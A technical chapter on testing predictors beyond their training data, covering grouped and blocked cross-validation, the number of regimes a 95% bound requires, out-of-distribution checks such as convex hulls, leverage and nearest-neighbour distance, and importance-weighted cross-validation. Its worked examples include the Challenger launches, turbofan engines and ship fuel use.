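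### Matching the split to the intended use

The analyst first writes down what kind of unit will be new when the predictor is used, then assigns every labelled point to a unit of that kind.

| What the analyst holds out | What the score estimates | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machines or patients | Error on another machine or patient from the same population | Each one has many measurements, and others will follow |
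| The latest block of time | Error in the next period, if conditions drift as before | A predictor fitted to the past will run in the future |
| Blocks of space | Error at some distance from any measured site | The predictor will fill in places without sensors |
| Clusters of similar inputs | Error on a kind of input unlike the rest | New designs or materials will differ in many variables at once |
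| One operating regime, such as a fuel or a fault type | Error under another regime of the same general sort | The machine will run in a mode that has no data yet |
| The severe end of one variable | Error when extrapolating by a similar distance | The machine will run hotter, faster or for longer |

Every step that learns from data, including scaling the inputs, tuning model complexity and setting interval widths, must run without the held-out units. The analyst should also record the error on each unit separately, because an average over ten machines can hide a failure on one of them.

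Prediction intervals can cover a smaller share of readings in a later season than they do on random held-out points. Lawal and colleagues trained four methods on air-quality data from before December and tested them through the winter. On random held-out hours from the earlier period, the 95% intervals covered between 93% and 97% of carbon monoxide readings. From December to March, monthly coverage was 69% to 74% for a Gaussian process and 86% to 93% for a conformal method built on trees. Holding out the autumn would have tested a change of season, though a milder one.

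In 2017 Roberts and colleagues reviewed this problem for ecological data with structure in time, space, groups or evolutionary descent. Random cross-validation often seriously underestimated the prediction error on such data. In their simulations and case studies, splitting the data by blocks almost always gave a better estimate of the error under new conditions. They recommend splitting by blocks even when the fitted model's errors show no visible correlation.

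Materials scientists often cannot name one variable that makes a material new. In 2018 Meredig and colleagues therefore proposed leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation, in which an algorithm groups materials by their inputs and each group in turn serves as the test set. They found that ordinary cross-validation overstated how well predictors would do in the search for new materials. However, holding out a whole category of materials does not necessarily test a predictor in a region without data. In 2025 Li and colleagues reported more than 700 tests that left out whole chemical elements or types of crystal structure, and most predictors still did well. Most of the held-out materials lay in parts of the input space that the training data covered well, and the failures came mainly from tests where they did not.

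A severity split of the *Challenger* flights would fit the logistic curve to the 19 flights at 66°F or warmer and test it on the four coldest, at 53 to 63°F. The 19 flights had four damaged field joints out of 114, with damage slightly more common on the warmer launches, so the fitted curve wrongly predicts less damage at lower temperatures. It predicts about 0.6 damaged joints on the four cold flights, which actually had five. If the curve were right, the probability of at least five would be below 1 in 1,000. The higher leak-check pressure used on all four cold flights may account for some of the excess. Even so, the curve underestimated the damage when extrapolated by 3 to 13 degrees, which is a strong reason to distrust an extrapolation of 22 degrees.

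One threshold gives only one such test. The analyst can move the threshold to see how the error grows with distance, then repeat the test at the other end of the variable's range and for other inputs. A predictor that passes all these tests may still fail just outside the tested region, because every held-out point lies inside it.

### Rows from the same engine

Splitting by machine matters even when conditions do not change. Lawal and colleagues tested this on simulated aircraft engines that run until they fail. Each engine contributes many rows, and the predictor estimates how many cycles of life remain, up to a cap of 125. In one version, they set the conformal interval widths from the errors on whole engines kept out of fitting. In the other, they used errors on rows drawn at random from all the training engines, so the predictor had already seen other rows from the same engines. They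 tested both versions on new engines with the same type of fault.

With whole engines held out, a standard conformal method with constant-width intervals covered 96% of outcomes overall and 90% in the worst band of remaining life. With random rows held out instead, its coverage fell to 90% overall and 78% in the worst band. Three other, more elaborate conformal methods lost between one and five percentage points overall, but one of them lost 11 points in its worst band.

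This happens because neighbouring rows are nearly identical. The sensor inputs are averages over ten cycles, so two successive rows share nine of their ten readings, and their remaining lives differ by at most one cycle. Errors on random rows therefore partly reflect how well the predictor has memorised an engine. These errors were too small, so the intervals shrank from 66% to 50% of the full range of outcomes, or from about 82 to 62 cycles. The narrower intervals would look like an improvement, and checking them on more random rows from the same engines would not reveal the problem, because those rows are exchangeable with the ones that set the widths.

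### Flexible and engineering-based models of ship fuel

Holding out a regime can also help decide which type of model to trust outside the data. In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) predicted the yearly fuel consumption of cargo ships from their hourly tracks. In the official engineering calculation, main-engine power rises with the cube of speed. Some models keep this equation but estimate its coefficients, while the most flexible ones, such as random forests, learn the whole relation from the data. The researchers first fitted the models to records of dry bulk ships from 2019 and 2020 and tested them on 2021. Every fitted model came within a few percent of total reported consumption, whereas the official calculation was 6.5% too high.

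They then fitted the models to three quartiles of ship size and predicted the fourth. Tree-based models tended to predict too much fuel for the smallest ships and too little for the largest, and these errors were largest in models without an engineering equation. Models that used physics to determine how fuel use changes with ship size generally did better. The pattern was clearer when the researchers trained on dry bulk ships and tested on container ships, or the reverse. The official calculation with two fitted constants stayed within a few percent in both cases, and the purely data-driven models did worst.

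Models with fixed physics were not the most accurate on every split. When the researchers held out the slowest or fastest quartile of dry bulk ships, models fixed to the official speed relation were inaccurate in both cases, and models that estimated the relation did considerably better. For container ships, the fixed models stayed within about 10%. These scores all compare fleet totals, so errors on individual ships can cancel.

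Even a good score on the slowest quartile does not show what would happen if ships slowed down. A speed limit would slow the same ships, whereas the slowest quartile contains different ships, which may sail slowly for reasons that also affect their fuel use. When Kasahara and colleagues lowered every ship's speed by up to 20% in the inputs, the data-driven models predicted almost no fuel savings, while the official calculation predicted large savings. In an illustrative cost-benefit calculation, whether slowing down by 5% or 10% was worthwhile depended on which prediction was used. Nobody has observed the outcome of such a slowdown, so the study cannot show which prediction is right.

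Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) also compared flexible and theory-based models in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They predicted what sure payment people would accept in place of a lottery, using data from 44 groups of subjects. They fitted each model to one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by roughly the lowest error achievable on the second group. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for a standard economic model, and 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest. But among groups that had faced the same lotteries, the ranges were nearly identical. The random forest's disadvantage therefore seems to come mainly from new inputs rather than new people.

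### How many regimes a 95% claim needs

Suppose an analyst fits a predictor once and scores it on k regimes that had no part in the fitting. Call the errors e₁ to eₖ, and the error on the next regime eₖ₊₁. If the k + 1 regimes are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest error, so

P(eₖ₊₁ > max(e₁, …, eₖ)) ≤ 1/(k + 1)

The worst error across k regimes is a 95% bound on the error in the next regime only if 1/(k + 1) is at most 0.05, which takes at least 19 regimes. With four regimes, the chance that the next error is worse can be as high as 20%. The formula does not depend on the number of rows, so ten thousand rows from four engines still count as four regimes.

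"Error" can be any number that the analyst computes from a regime, and the choice determines what the guarantee means. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of coverage. Under the weaker kind, an interval contains a single outcome from a new regime with probability 95%. A method could achieve this by covering every outcome in 19 regimes out of 20 and none in the last. Under the stronger kind, there is a stated probability that the intervals cover at least 95% of the outcomes in the new regime. To get this, the analyst can find the half-width that covers 95% of the outcomes in each of 19 regimes and use the largest.

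Refitting the predictor for each held-out set weakens the guarantee. Andrews and colleagues consider an analyst who has n regimes, fits the predictor to every possible choice of r of them and tests each fit on all the others. They prove that, with probability at least (n − r)/(n + 1), a predictor fitted to r randomly chosen regimes will do no worse on a new regime than the worst of these results. Leave-one-regime-out validation fits to all but one regime, so r = n − 1 and the guaranteed probability is only 1/(n + 1). With 19 regimes, that is 5% instead of 95%. The scores are usually a much better guide than the guarantee suggests, because leaving out one regime rarely changes a predictor much, but the theorem does not ensure this. An analyst can get the 95% guarantee by fitting once to some regimes and keeping 19 others for scoring only.

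The analyst cannot also use those 19 regimes to choose the predictor. If the analyst picks the best of K candidates by their scores on the same k regimes, adding up the candidates' separate risks gives a bound of K/(k + 1). Fifty candidates would then need 999 regimes for the same bound, so choosing the predictor on other regimes first takes far fewer regimes.

Regimes are also easy to overcount. The 44 groups of subjects come from only 14 papers, one of which supplied 30 of them. If the next group will come from a new paper, there are 14 regimes and the bound is 1/15 (6.7%) instead of 1/45 (2.2%). *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) also states the assumption that the number of observations in a group carries no information about how the group behaves. Maintenance records can violate this if operators retire bad engines early, because the long records then come from good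 engines.

### Why the most extreme regime is different

Suppose the electric-bus company has tested its predictor of driving range in 19 cities and wants to use it in a twentieth, which is colder than all of them. If the error grows steadily with cold, the coldest of the 20 cities always has the largest error. A city picked at random from the 20 would be the coldest one time in 20, so the average risk of exceeding the worst error in the other 19 is 5%. But the company knows that its new city is the coldest, so the 5% bound doesn't apply, and the chance of exceeding the worst earlier error is 100%.

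A weaker guarantee holds when the old and new populations of regimes differ somewhat. Andrews and colleagues assume that each regime's probability in the new population is between 1/Γ and Γ times its probability in the old one. For a predictor fitted in advance, the guarantee then falls from k/(k + 1) to k/(k + Γ²). With Γ = 2, a 95% bound needs 76 regimes instead of 19. If the new population includes colder cities than any in the old one, no finite Γ satisfies the assumption and the guarantee no longer holds.

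One way around this is to treat each extrapolation, rather than each regime, as the unit. Andrews and colleagues note that their results extend to pairs of an old and a new domain if the pairs are drawn independently from one population. Suppose a pump maker has already tested 19 pump designs at speeds a fifth above their original test range. For each design, the analyst fits the predictor to the slower speeds and scores it on the faster ones. If a twentieth design is exchangeable with the others, its error exceeds the worst earlier one with probability at most 5%. This method needs far fewer than 185 shifts because it bounds the next error by the worst so far, instead of estimating an average to within 0.10. It still requires that the twentieth design wasn't chosen for being unusual and that its step in speed is comparable to the others.

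### Choosing a predictor by its held-out regimes

Random validation points are a poor guide to performance under hard shift, so tuning on held-out regimes seems a natural alternative. The best-known evidence comes from image classification, where researchers had designed many algorithms to recognise objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches after training on photographs. In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared these algorithms under one protocol in the DomainBed benchmark. As Lawal and colleagues recount, ordinary training that minimises the average loss matched most of the specialised algorithms once it was carefully tuned. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also criticised "oracle" selection, in which researchers choose settings by their score on the test regime, which is impossible before deployment.

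In DomainBed's comparison of selection methods, choosing a model by its leave-one-regime-out score did somewhat worse than choosing by its score on random held-out points from the training regimes. One likely reason is that holding out a whole regime leaves less variety to learn from. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, still found no algorithm with a large improvement across different kinds of shift. They suggest putting more effort into finding where an existing model works and where it fails. They also warn that information about the test data can leak in through pretraining, the earlier training of a network on a large general collection. If that collection contains sketches, a model tested on held-out sketches has already been trained on sketches.

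In the shipping study, Kasahara and colleagues based their cost-benefit calculation on the data-driven models with the lowest average error on the held-out quartiles of size, distance and speed. These models still predicted hardly any response to a change in speed. Held-out regimes are therefore better for eliminating models than for showing that the remaining one is right. For a safety claim, the analyst should compare models by their error in the worst held-out regime, since a model can have a low average error and still fail in one regime.

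### When blocked splits are too pessimistic

A power company predicting next year's output at the same plant, in the same range of weather, does not need a test on unseen temperatures. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that blocks that follow a gradient such as temperature force the predictor to extrapolate, so they overstate its error between measured points. Wadoux and colleagues went further in their 2021 paper *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. In their tests on a map of forest biomass, random folds gave less biased estimates than spatial blocks.

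The objection is correct for such uses. Excessive pessimism can keep a safe machine out of service or lead the analyst to choose a model that is too rigid for the data. The analyst should therefore hold out only what will be new. If new engines will run under familiar conditions, that means holding out whole engines and checking that the remaining ones still cover the same range of inputs. Holding out random rows is enough only if the same engines will run under the same conditions.

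But holding out random points isn't always reliable inside the tested region either. The turbofan intervals lost coverage even though conditions did not change, and Wadoux and colleagues found that random folds also worked poorly when the samples were strongly clustered. If a predictor will serve both familiar and new engines, the analyst can report a score for each. For the constant-width turbofan intervals with widths set from random rows, those scores would be about 95% coverage for familiar engines and 90% for new ones.

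## Checking whether a new input lies beyond the data

Separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar conditions are useful only if someone can tell which inputs are familiar. The checks below compare a new input x with the n old inputs in the labelled data, each described by d variables. They don't use outcomes, so an engineer can run them before the machine enters the new conditions. They appear in the order a practitioner would normally try them, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

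### Ranges and the convex hull

The simplest check compares each variable with its old minimum and maximum, which takes 2d comparisons for d variables. A temperature of 31°F fails because it is 22 degrees outside the old range. New inputs from the same distribution as the old ones can fail too. For a continuous variable, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so it falls outside the range of the n old values with probability 2/(n + 1). With 1,000 old inputs and 100 independent variables, about 18% of new inputs from the same distribution fall outside at least one range.

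The more serious weakness is that the check ignores combinations of values. Suppose a pump has run fast under light loads and slowly under heavy loads. Running it fast under a heavy load would be new, yet the speed and the load would each lie within their ranges.

The convex hull catches this case. It is the set of all weighted averages of the old inputs, so x lies inside it if there are weights λ₁ to λₙ with

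x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

For two variables, the hull is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the data. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) tests whether x is in the hull with a linear programme that searches for suitable weights. If none exist, x lies outside. The programme has one unknown per old input and must be solved again for each new input. According to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), in 1994 Courrieu first used the hull to mark where a neural network is valid, and the test still requires a lot of computation when there are many points.

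The convex hull covers gaps in the data. If the pump has run at 1,000 and 3,000 revolutions per minute but never in between, 2,000 still lies inside the hull. With many variables, the hull has the opposite problem and excludes almost every new input.

### Why nearly every point is outside the hull in high dimension

A point lies outside the hull if it is further out than every old point in some direction. Suppose there are a million old inputs, each with 100 independent standard normal variables. A new input from the same distribution lies about √100 = 10 from the centre. Along the direction from the centre to that input, the position of each old input is a standard normal number, and the largest of a million such numbers is about 5. The new input is therefore further out than all of them. It would take roughly 10²³ old inputs before one was likely to reach as far.

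*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for n points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in their convex hull tends to 1 if n is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if it is below. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. The geometric reason, given in an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume is in the outer 5% of the radius.

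Balestriero and colleagues also passed training and test images through a trained network, kept a random 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 internal features, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images.

| Image collection | Training images | Inside the hull, 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
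| ImageNet (photographs) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Having closely related variables does not necessarily avoid this problem. In the same paper's simulations, the problem was just as severe for data on a one-dimensional curve if the curve bent through many dimensions. Its severity depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A hundred sensors may all respond to a single quantity, such as load, but if their responses have different shapes, the data can still span a flat space of many dimensions.

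If extrapolation means predicting outside the convex hull of the training data, almost every prediction from many variables is an extrapolation, even on ordinary held-out points. Balestriero and colleagues correctly conclude that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate how well a predictor will perform, but this does not make predicting beyond the data generally safe. Their networks do well on test images because those images come from the same distribution as the training images, whether or not they lie in the hull. With many variables, it is more useful to ask whether a new input is further from the data than held-out inputs usually are. *Over-parameterization* (2022) supports this approach, finding that test images lie outside the hull but only to a limited extent.

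### Leverage and Mahalanobis distance

Leverage measures how strongly a least-squares prediction at x depends on noise in the old outcomes. If the noise has variance σ², the fitted value at x has variance σ²·h(x), where h is the leverage. For a straight line,

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the old inputs. In the list published by Montana State University, the 23 launch temperatures have a mean of 69.6°F, and their squared deviations from it sum to 1,096. Hence

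h(31) = 1/23 + (31 − 69.6)²/1,096 ≈ 0.04 + 1.36 = 1.40

The average leverage of the inputs in the fitting data is p/n, where p is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of inputs. A common warning level is three times that average, which here is 6/23 = 0.26. The planned launch has a leverage more than five times the warning level, which puts it above 1, the maximum for any input in the fitting data. Even the coldest flight on record, at 53°F, is slightly over the warning level, with a leverage of 0.29.

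Computing leverage requires one matrix inversion for the whole data set. Its weakness is that it assumes the model is correct. A prediction interval is proportional to √(1 + h), so the interval at 31°F is only about 1.5 times as wide as the one at the mean temperature. This is a small increase for a 22-degree extrapolation, because the formula treats the straight line as certain. If the analyst adds the square of temperature to the model, the leverage at 31°F rises from 1.4 to about 21 and the interval becomes three times as wide, although the data and the launch temperature are the same.

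Mahalanobis distance D drops the reference to a particular model. It measures how far x is from the mean of the old inputs, in units that allow for their spread and correlation:

D² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

S is the covariance matrix of the old inputs. For one variable, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean, which is 5.5 for the launch. D is more useful when variables are correlated. Suppose two temperature sensors on a bearing have a correlation of 0.95. If both read 1.5 standard deviations above their means, D is 1.5. If one reads 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, D is 9.5, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

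For a linear model with an intercept, leverage h and Mahalanobis distance D are related by h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where n is the number of old inputs. They therefore rank new inputs in the same order, so only one is needed. Estimating the covariance matrix S, which D depends on, requires many more old inputs than variables. Both measures assume that the data form a single cloud around their mean. If a pump has equal numbers of records at 1,000 and 3,000 revolutions per minute, D is zero at 2,000, where there are no records.

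### Nearest neighbours and the area of applicability

The distance from x to the closest old input reveals such gaps. Computing it takes n distance calculations for each new input, which is fast for most engineering data sets. The analyst must decide how to scale the variables, though, and a single stray record can make the distance small in an otherwise empty region.

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, turned this distance into a method for maps, where ecologists often predict for whole continents from a few clusters of field sites. They divide each variable by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance in the fitted predictor, measured by how much the error grows when that variable is shuffled. The dissimilarity index is then

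DI(x) = (distance from x to the nearest old input) / (average distance between pairs of old inputs)

To set the threshold, the analyst computes the index for each old input using the nearest old input in a different cross-validation fold, since inputs in the same fold were held out when cross-validation scored it. The "area of applicability" contains every input whose index is below the 95th percentile of these values. Inside it, the cross-validation error should hold on average. Holding out whole regions raises both the threshold and the cross-validation error, which widens the area and increases the stated error.

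For the shuttle flights, the average distance between pairs is 8.0°F, so 31°F has an index of 22/8.0, or about 2.8. If each flight is its own fold, the 95th percentile is 0.36, which corresponds to 2.9°F. The area of applicability then ends at about 50°F.

To choose the percentile, Meyer and Pebesma simulated 972 mapping tasks from European climate data, with 25 to 100 sampled sites each and a true value known everywhere. At the 95th percentile, the average gap between the cross-validation error and the actual error inside the area was 0.002, on an outcome that ran from 0 to 1 in their worked example. Outside the area, the actual error was considerably higher than the cross-validation error. The close agreement inside the area is partly a result of picking the percentile that gave it, but the contrast between inside and outside is not. Their later version, described in *waywiser* (2023),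 sets the threshold at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, which gives 2.5°F instead of 2.9°F for the shuttle. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the old inputs within the threshold distance, which helps with the stray record.

The importance weights can cause the index to miss a change in a variable that barely varied in the old data. Such a variable can't have contributed much to the predictor, so it receives a weight near zero. If every pump record comes from a factory kept at 20 to 22°C, room temperature gets almost no weight, and the index may stay low for a pump in a freezer. An unweighted range check would detect the temperature difference, so it is worth running even when a more elaborate method is available.

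### Classifiers and the spread of predictions

With a batch of new inputs, the analyst can label old inputs 0 and new ones 1, train a classifier to separate them, and score it on held-out inputs from both groups. The usual score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random new input above a random old one. A value of 0.5 means the classifier has found no difference. This requires fitting one more model, whose output also yields the density ratios needed for reweighting.

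The score is for the whole batch, so it can miss a few dangerous inputs. If 1% of the new inputs are plainly different and the rest are ordinary, the best possible score is 0.505. The classifier's outputs for individual inputs are more informative but not fully reliable. One of the conformal methods that Lawal and colleagues tested uses such a classifier to decide when to abstain. On the five datasets with no overlap, it abstained on 98% of new points on average. But for concrete older than any in the training data, it still gave intervals for about eight specimens per run, and these covered only 67% of the outcomes.

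The remaining check uses the predictor itself. For a Gaussian process with kernel k, the variance of the estimated function at x is

v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

where kₓ holds the kernel values between x and each old input, K those among the old inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. The measured outcomes do not appear in the formula. They affect v only through the kernel's settings, so v is really another distance from the data, on a scale that the kernel sets. Take a common kernel, exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a chosen length. For a single noiseless record 22 degrees away, v is 99% of its maximum if ℓ is 10 degrees and 18% if ℓ is 50. The time to fit grows with the cube of n.

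The analyst can also fit an ensemble of predictors and measure how much their predictions at x differ. This works only if the predictions diverge beyond the data, and the predictions of decision trees do not. In the engineering benchmark, the interval widths from two tree-based quantile methods correlated only weakly with the actual errors under hard shift (the median rank correlation was just over 0.2).

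### When a detector can work at all

Computer scientists call these checks out-of-distribution detection. In the theoretical version, a learner is trained only on inputs from one distribution. It is then given a mixture in which a share α comes from a foreign distribution, and it must accept inputs from the training distribution and reject the rest. Its risk is the share of inputs it misclassifies. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training inputs, can bring this risk as close as desired to the lowest achievable for every pair of distributions under consideration.

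Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that this is impossible without restrictions on the pairs. One obstacle is overlap. Where both distributions produce the same inputs, the better choice depends on α. If foreign inputs are rare, the learner should accept, and if they are common, it should reject. But α does not affect the training data, so nothing in those data can settle the choice. The formal proof rests on a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy:

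lowest risk on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest risk on old inputs + α × lowest risk on foreign inputs

The right-hand side is zero because a rule that accepts every input makes no mistakes on old inputs, and a rule that rejects every input makes none on foreign inputs. When old and foreign inputs overlap, the left-hand side is positive because no single rule can avoid both kinds of mistake.

Ruling out overlap between ordinary and foreign inputs does not make detection learnable either. Fang and colleagues proved this for families of rules with limited flexibility. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to all rules, even when the number of old inputs needed may differ from one distribution to another. Any finite sample of old inputs is compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions, because foreign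 inputs could lie in any of the gaps between the sampled points. To be safe against all of these pairs, a learner must reject nearly everything it has not seen, including most ordinary inputs. If α is the share of inputs that are foreign, no learner can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for every pair. When 10% of inputs are foreign, that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of accepting everything. The proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that limited flexibility would make detection learnable whenever a perfect rule exists.

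Detection becomes possible under stronger assumptions.

| What the analyst knows, besides no overlap | Can a detector be learned? | Where this might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign inputs are more than a known distance τ from any the old process can produce | Yes, by accepting everything within τ of an old input | A broken sensor, or a different type of machine |
| The density of either population changes no faster than a known rate | Yes, by a similar distance or density rule | Noisy physical variables, if the rate is really known |
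| Old inputs fill a convex region and do not pile up on its boundary | Yes, with the convex hull, but no sample size is enough for all cases | A few continuous settings |
| There are only finitely many possible inputs | Yes, with a large enough network | Switch positions and other discrete settings |

The guarantee for the distance rule is easy to prove. Every foreign input is more than τ from every old one, so the rule never accepts a foreign input, and as old inputs accumulate, the balls of radius τ around them cover more of the old distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if that distribution has a known maximum extent, one sample size works for all cases. These results justify the nearest-neighbour check. They also show that the convex hull can fail. If nearly all old inputs lie on the edge of a circle, the hull of any finite sample misses almost all of them, much as it does in high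 dimension.

A gap of known size is plausible when something breaks or when the new inputs come from a different kind of machine. It is much less plausible when conditions drift, because a slightly colder winter produces inputs just beyond the old ones. Fang and colleagues describe detecting such near cases as an open question. Choosing τ also requires knowledge of the foreign process, which the old data do not contain.

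The result about overlap matters less to an engineer than it first appears. If the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed, the predictor was already tested on inputs that the old process also produces, so it doesn't matter which process produced them. Garov and Chaudhuri also see little point in trying to identify the source of an input in the overlap. If the relation has changed, even a perfect detector would not help.

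### An air-quality sensor that stayed within its old range

Every check in this section is a function of inputs alone, so none of them would react to the haulage firm's cheaper brake pads.

Lawal and colleagues used air-quality data from a low-cost device with five gas-sensing channels, which stood beside a certified analyser on an Italian city road from March 2004 to April 2005. The predictor estimated carbon monoxide from the five channels, temperature and two measures of humidity. From December onwards, at most 1.6% of the hours lay outside the range of the earlier data on any single variable, yet the Gaussian process's monthly coverage was only 0.69 to 0.74 that winter. Lawal and colleagues attribute the low coverage to winter conditions and ageing of the sensor, which changed how its response related to the gas.

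Out-of-range hours cannot explain the shortfall. With eight variables, at most 8 × 1.6% = 12.8% of the hours had any variable out of range, while the intervals missed about a quarter of all outcomes. So for at least 12% of the hours, every input was within its old range and the interval still missed the outcome. The monthly figures come from a single run, but the average coverage over five runs was about the same.

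The classifier did react to these data. The method that relies on it abstained on 68% of the winter hours, and the effective sample size of its calibration data fell to 33. The check would have warned an operator that the mix of inputs had changed, but not that the calibration had. For the power plant's hottest hours, the same method abstained more often, on 95% of points, yet the typical error of the other methods grew less, 1.4-fold compared with about twofold for the sensor. A stronger reaction from the check therefore does not reliably indicate a larger error.

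### What a failed check justifies

If an input fails the check, the held-out score does not apply to it. The prediction may still be right, and the failed check gives no basis for correcting it or for widening the interval by some chosen factor. The two sound responses are for the operator to abstain or for someone to measure outcomes under the new conditions.

A system needs a plan for when its predictor abstains, because it still has to act. Lawal and colleagues list a conservative default, an engineering margin, human review and a request for a measurement as options, and they recommend reporting how often the predictor abstains. The bus company, for example, could send out every bus with a full battery and on a short route whenever the temperature is below −5°C. This default is practical for three mornings a year, but if such temperatures last all winter, the company needs test drives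 in the cold.

The analyst should fix the threshold before seeing the new inputs, because afterwards they may be tempted to raise it until the machine is allowed to run. They can use held-out data to choose a threshold that a known share of ordinary inputs, say 2%, will fail.

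## Guarantees when the new region overlaps the tested one

New inputs that pass these checks resemble some of the old ones, but they may come in different proportions. The analyst can correct the held-out score for this by giving more weight to old records whose inputs will be more common in the new region.

Suppose that 95% of the plant's pump records come from low speed and 5% from full speed, and that next year the pump will spend half its time at each. If the predictor of bearing temperature is wrong by 1°C on average at low speed and by 4°C at full speed, its average error is 1.15°C on the old mix and 2.5°C on the new one. The density ratio is 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 for a low-speed record and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for a full-speed one. Multiplying each error by its ratio before averaging over this year's records gives 0.95 × 0.53 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 × 4 = 2.5°C, which is the average error for next year's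 mix.

In general, let L(x) be the average loss at input x and let w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x) be the density ratio. Then

average loss in the new region = ∫ L(x)·p_new(x) dx = ∫ L(x)·w(x)·p_old(x) dx

The last expression is an average over old inputs, so we can estimate it from held-out data. The identity requires the relation between input and outcome to stay the same, because otherwise L(x) differs between the two regions. It also requires p_old(x) to be positive wherever p_new(x) is, because otherwise the ratio is undefined.

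If the second condition fails for a share m of the new inputs, the weighted average leaves out their losses. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the true average loss can be anything from the weighted average to that average plus m. Suppose 30% of the bus company's winter trips will start below −5°C, and failures on the other 70% give a weighted average of 4%. The overall failure rate is then between 4% and 34%, and data from the old trips cannot narrow this range.

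The analyst rarely knows the density ratio and usually estimates it with a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and c(x) is its probability that x is new, the estimated ratio, or weight, is w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)). Small errors in c(x) change the weight most when the weight is already large. Raising c(x) from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the weight from 9 to 99.

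### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied the identity to the choice of a predictor. They multiply each held-out loss by the density ratio, which they call its importance, before averaging:

score = (1/n)·Σ w(xᵢ)·ℓ(f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Importance-weighted leave-one-out cross-validation holds out each of the n points in turn, fits a predictor to the rest, and multiplies its loss at the held-out point by the ratio of the new input density to the old one. The score is the average of these weighted losses. Its expected value equals the expected loss, in the new region, of a predictor fitted to n − 1 points. The proof applies the importance-weighting identity to each held-out point, so it works for any loss function and any fitting method. It assumes that the density ratio at the old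 inputs is finite and known.

A simple test of weighted cross-validation fits a straight line to 150 noisy points on a curve. The old inputs cluster around 1 (standard deviation 0.5) and the new ones around 2 (standard deviation 0.25). Each point has weight w(x)^λ in the fit, where w(x) is the density of new inputs at x divided by the density of old ones. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares, and λ = 1 gives full weighting. Full weighting fits the line for the new region, but the fits are unstable, so λ needs tuning. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average error in the new region was 0.077 when weighted cross-validation chose λ and 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation did. The best possible choice of λ in each repetition would have given 0.069. Replacing the true densities with estimates made the error only slightly larger.

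Weighting the fit matters here because a straight line is the wrong model. If the model were correct, an unweighted fit would also approach the truth as the data grew. Even then, an unweighted score would estimate the error for the wrong mix of inputs.

Sugiyama and colleagues call such problems extrapolation, but specify in a footnote that they mean a "weak" kind, in which the new region contains a few old points. In their example, the 150 points carry about as much information on the new region as ten points drawn from it would.

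### Why the weighted score is usually too low

An estimate can be right on average and still be misleading for most data sets. Suppose the pump's predictor always misses its tolerance at full speed and never at low speed, so next year's failure rate will be 50%. The analyst has ten held-out records. The probability that none of them is from full speed is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, and in that case the weighted failure rate is zero. If one is from full speed, the weighted rate is 10/10 = 100%, and if two are, it is 200%. The average over all possible data sets is 50%, but no single data set gives 50%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n would keep the rate from exceeding 100%, but the most likely result would still be zero.

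Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, studied this problem by simulating 10,000 data sets of each size. Their inputs had a standard deviation of 0.75 in the old region and 1 in the new one. With two points per data set, about twice as many estimates were too low as too high, but the high ones were further from the truth. Data sets with low estimates also led to a different choice of tuning setting from those with high ones. With 32 points or more, the difference nearly disappeared. They studied only one input variable and expect problems with more variables to need more data.

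Whether estimates of a predictor's error tend to be too high or too low depends on which region is wider. Kouw and Loog note that most estimates are too high if the old inputs are more spread out than the new ones. Extending a machine's use to rarer and more severe conditions is the dangerous case, where the estimate is usually too low.

Large weights also make the estimate noisy. If R is the true average loss in the new region, the variance of the weighted score for a fixed predictor is

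(1/n)·(E_new[w(x)·ℓ²] − R²)

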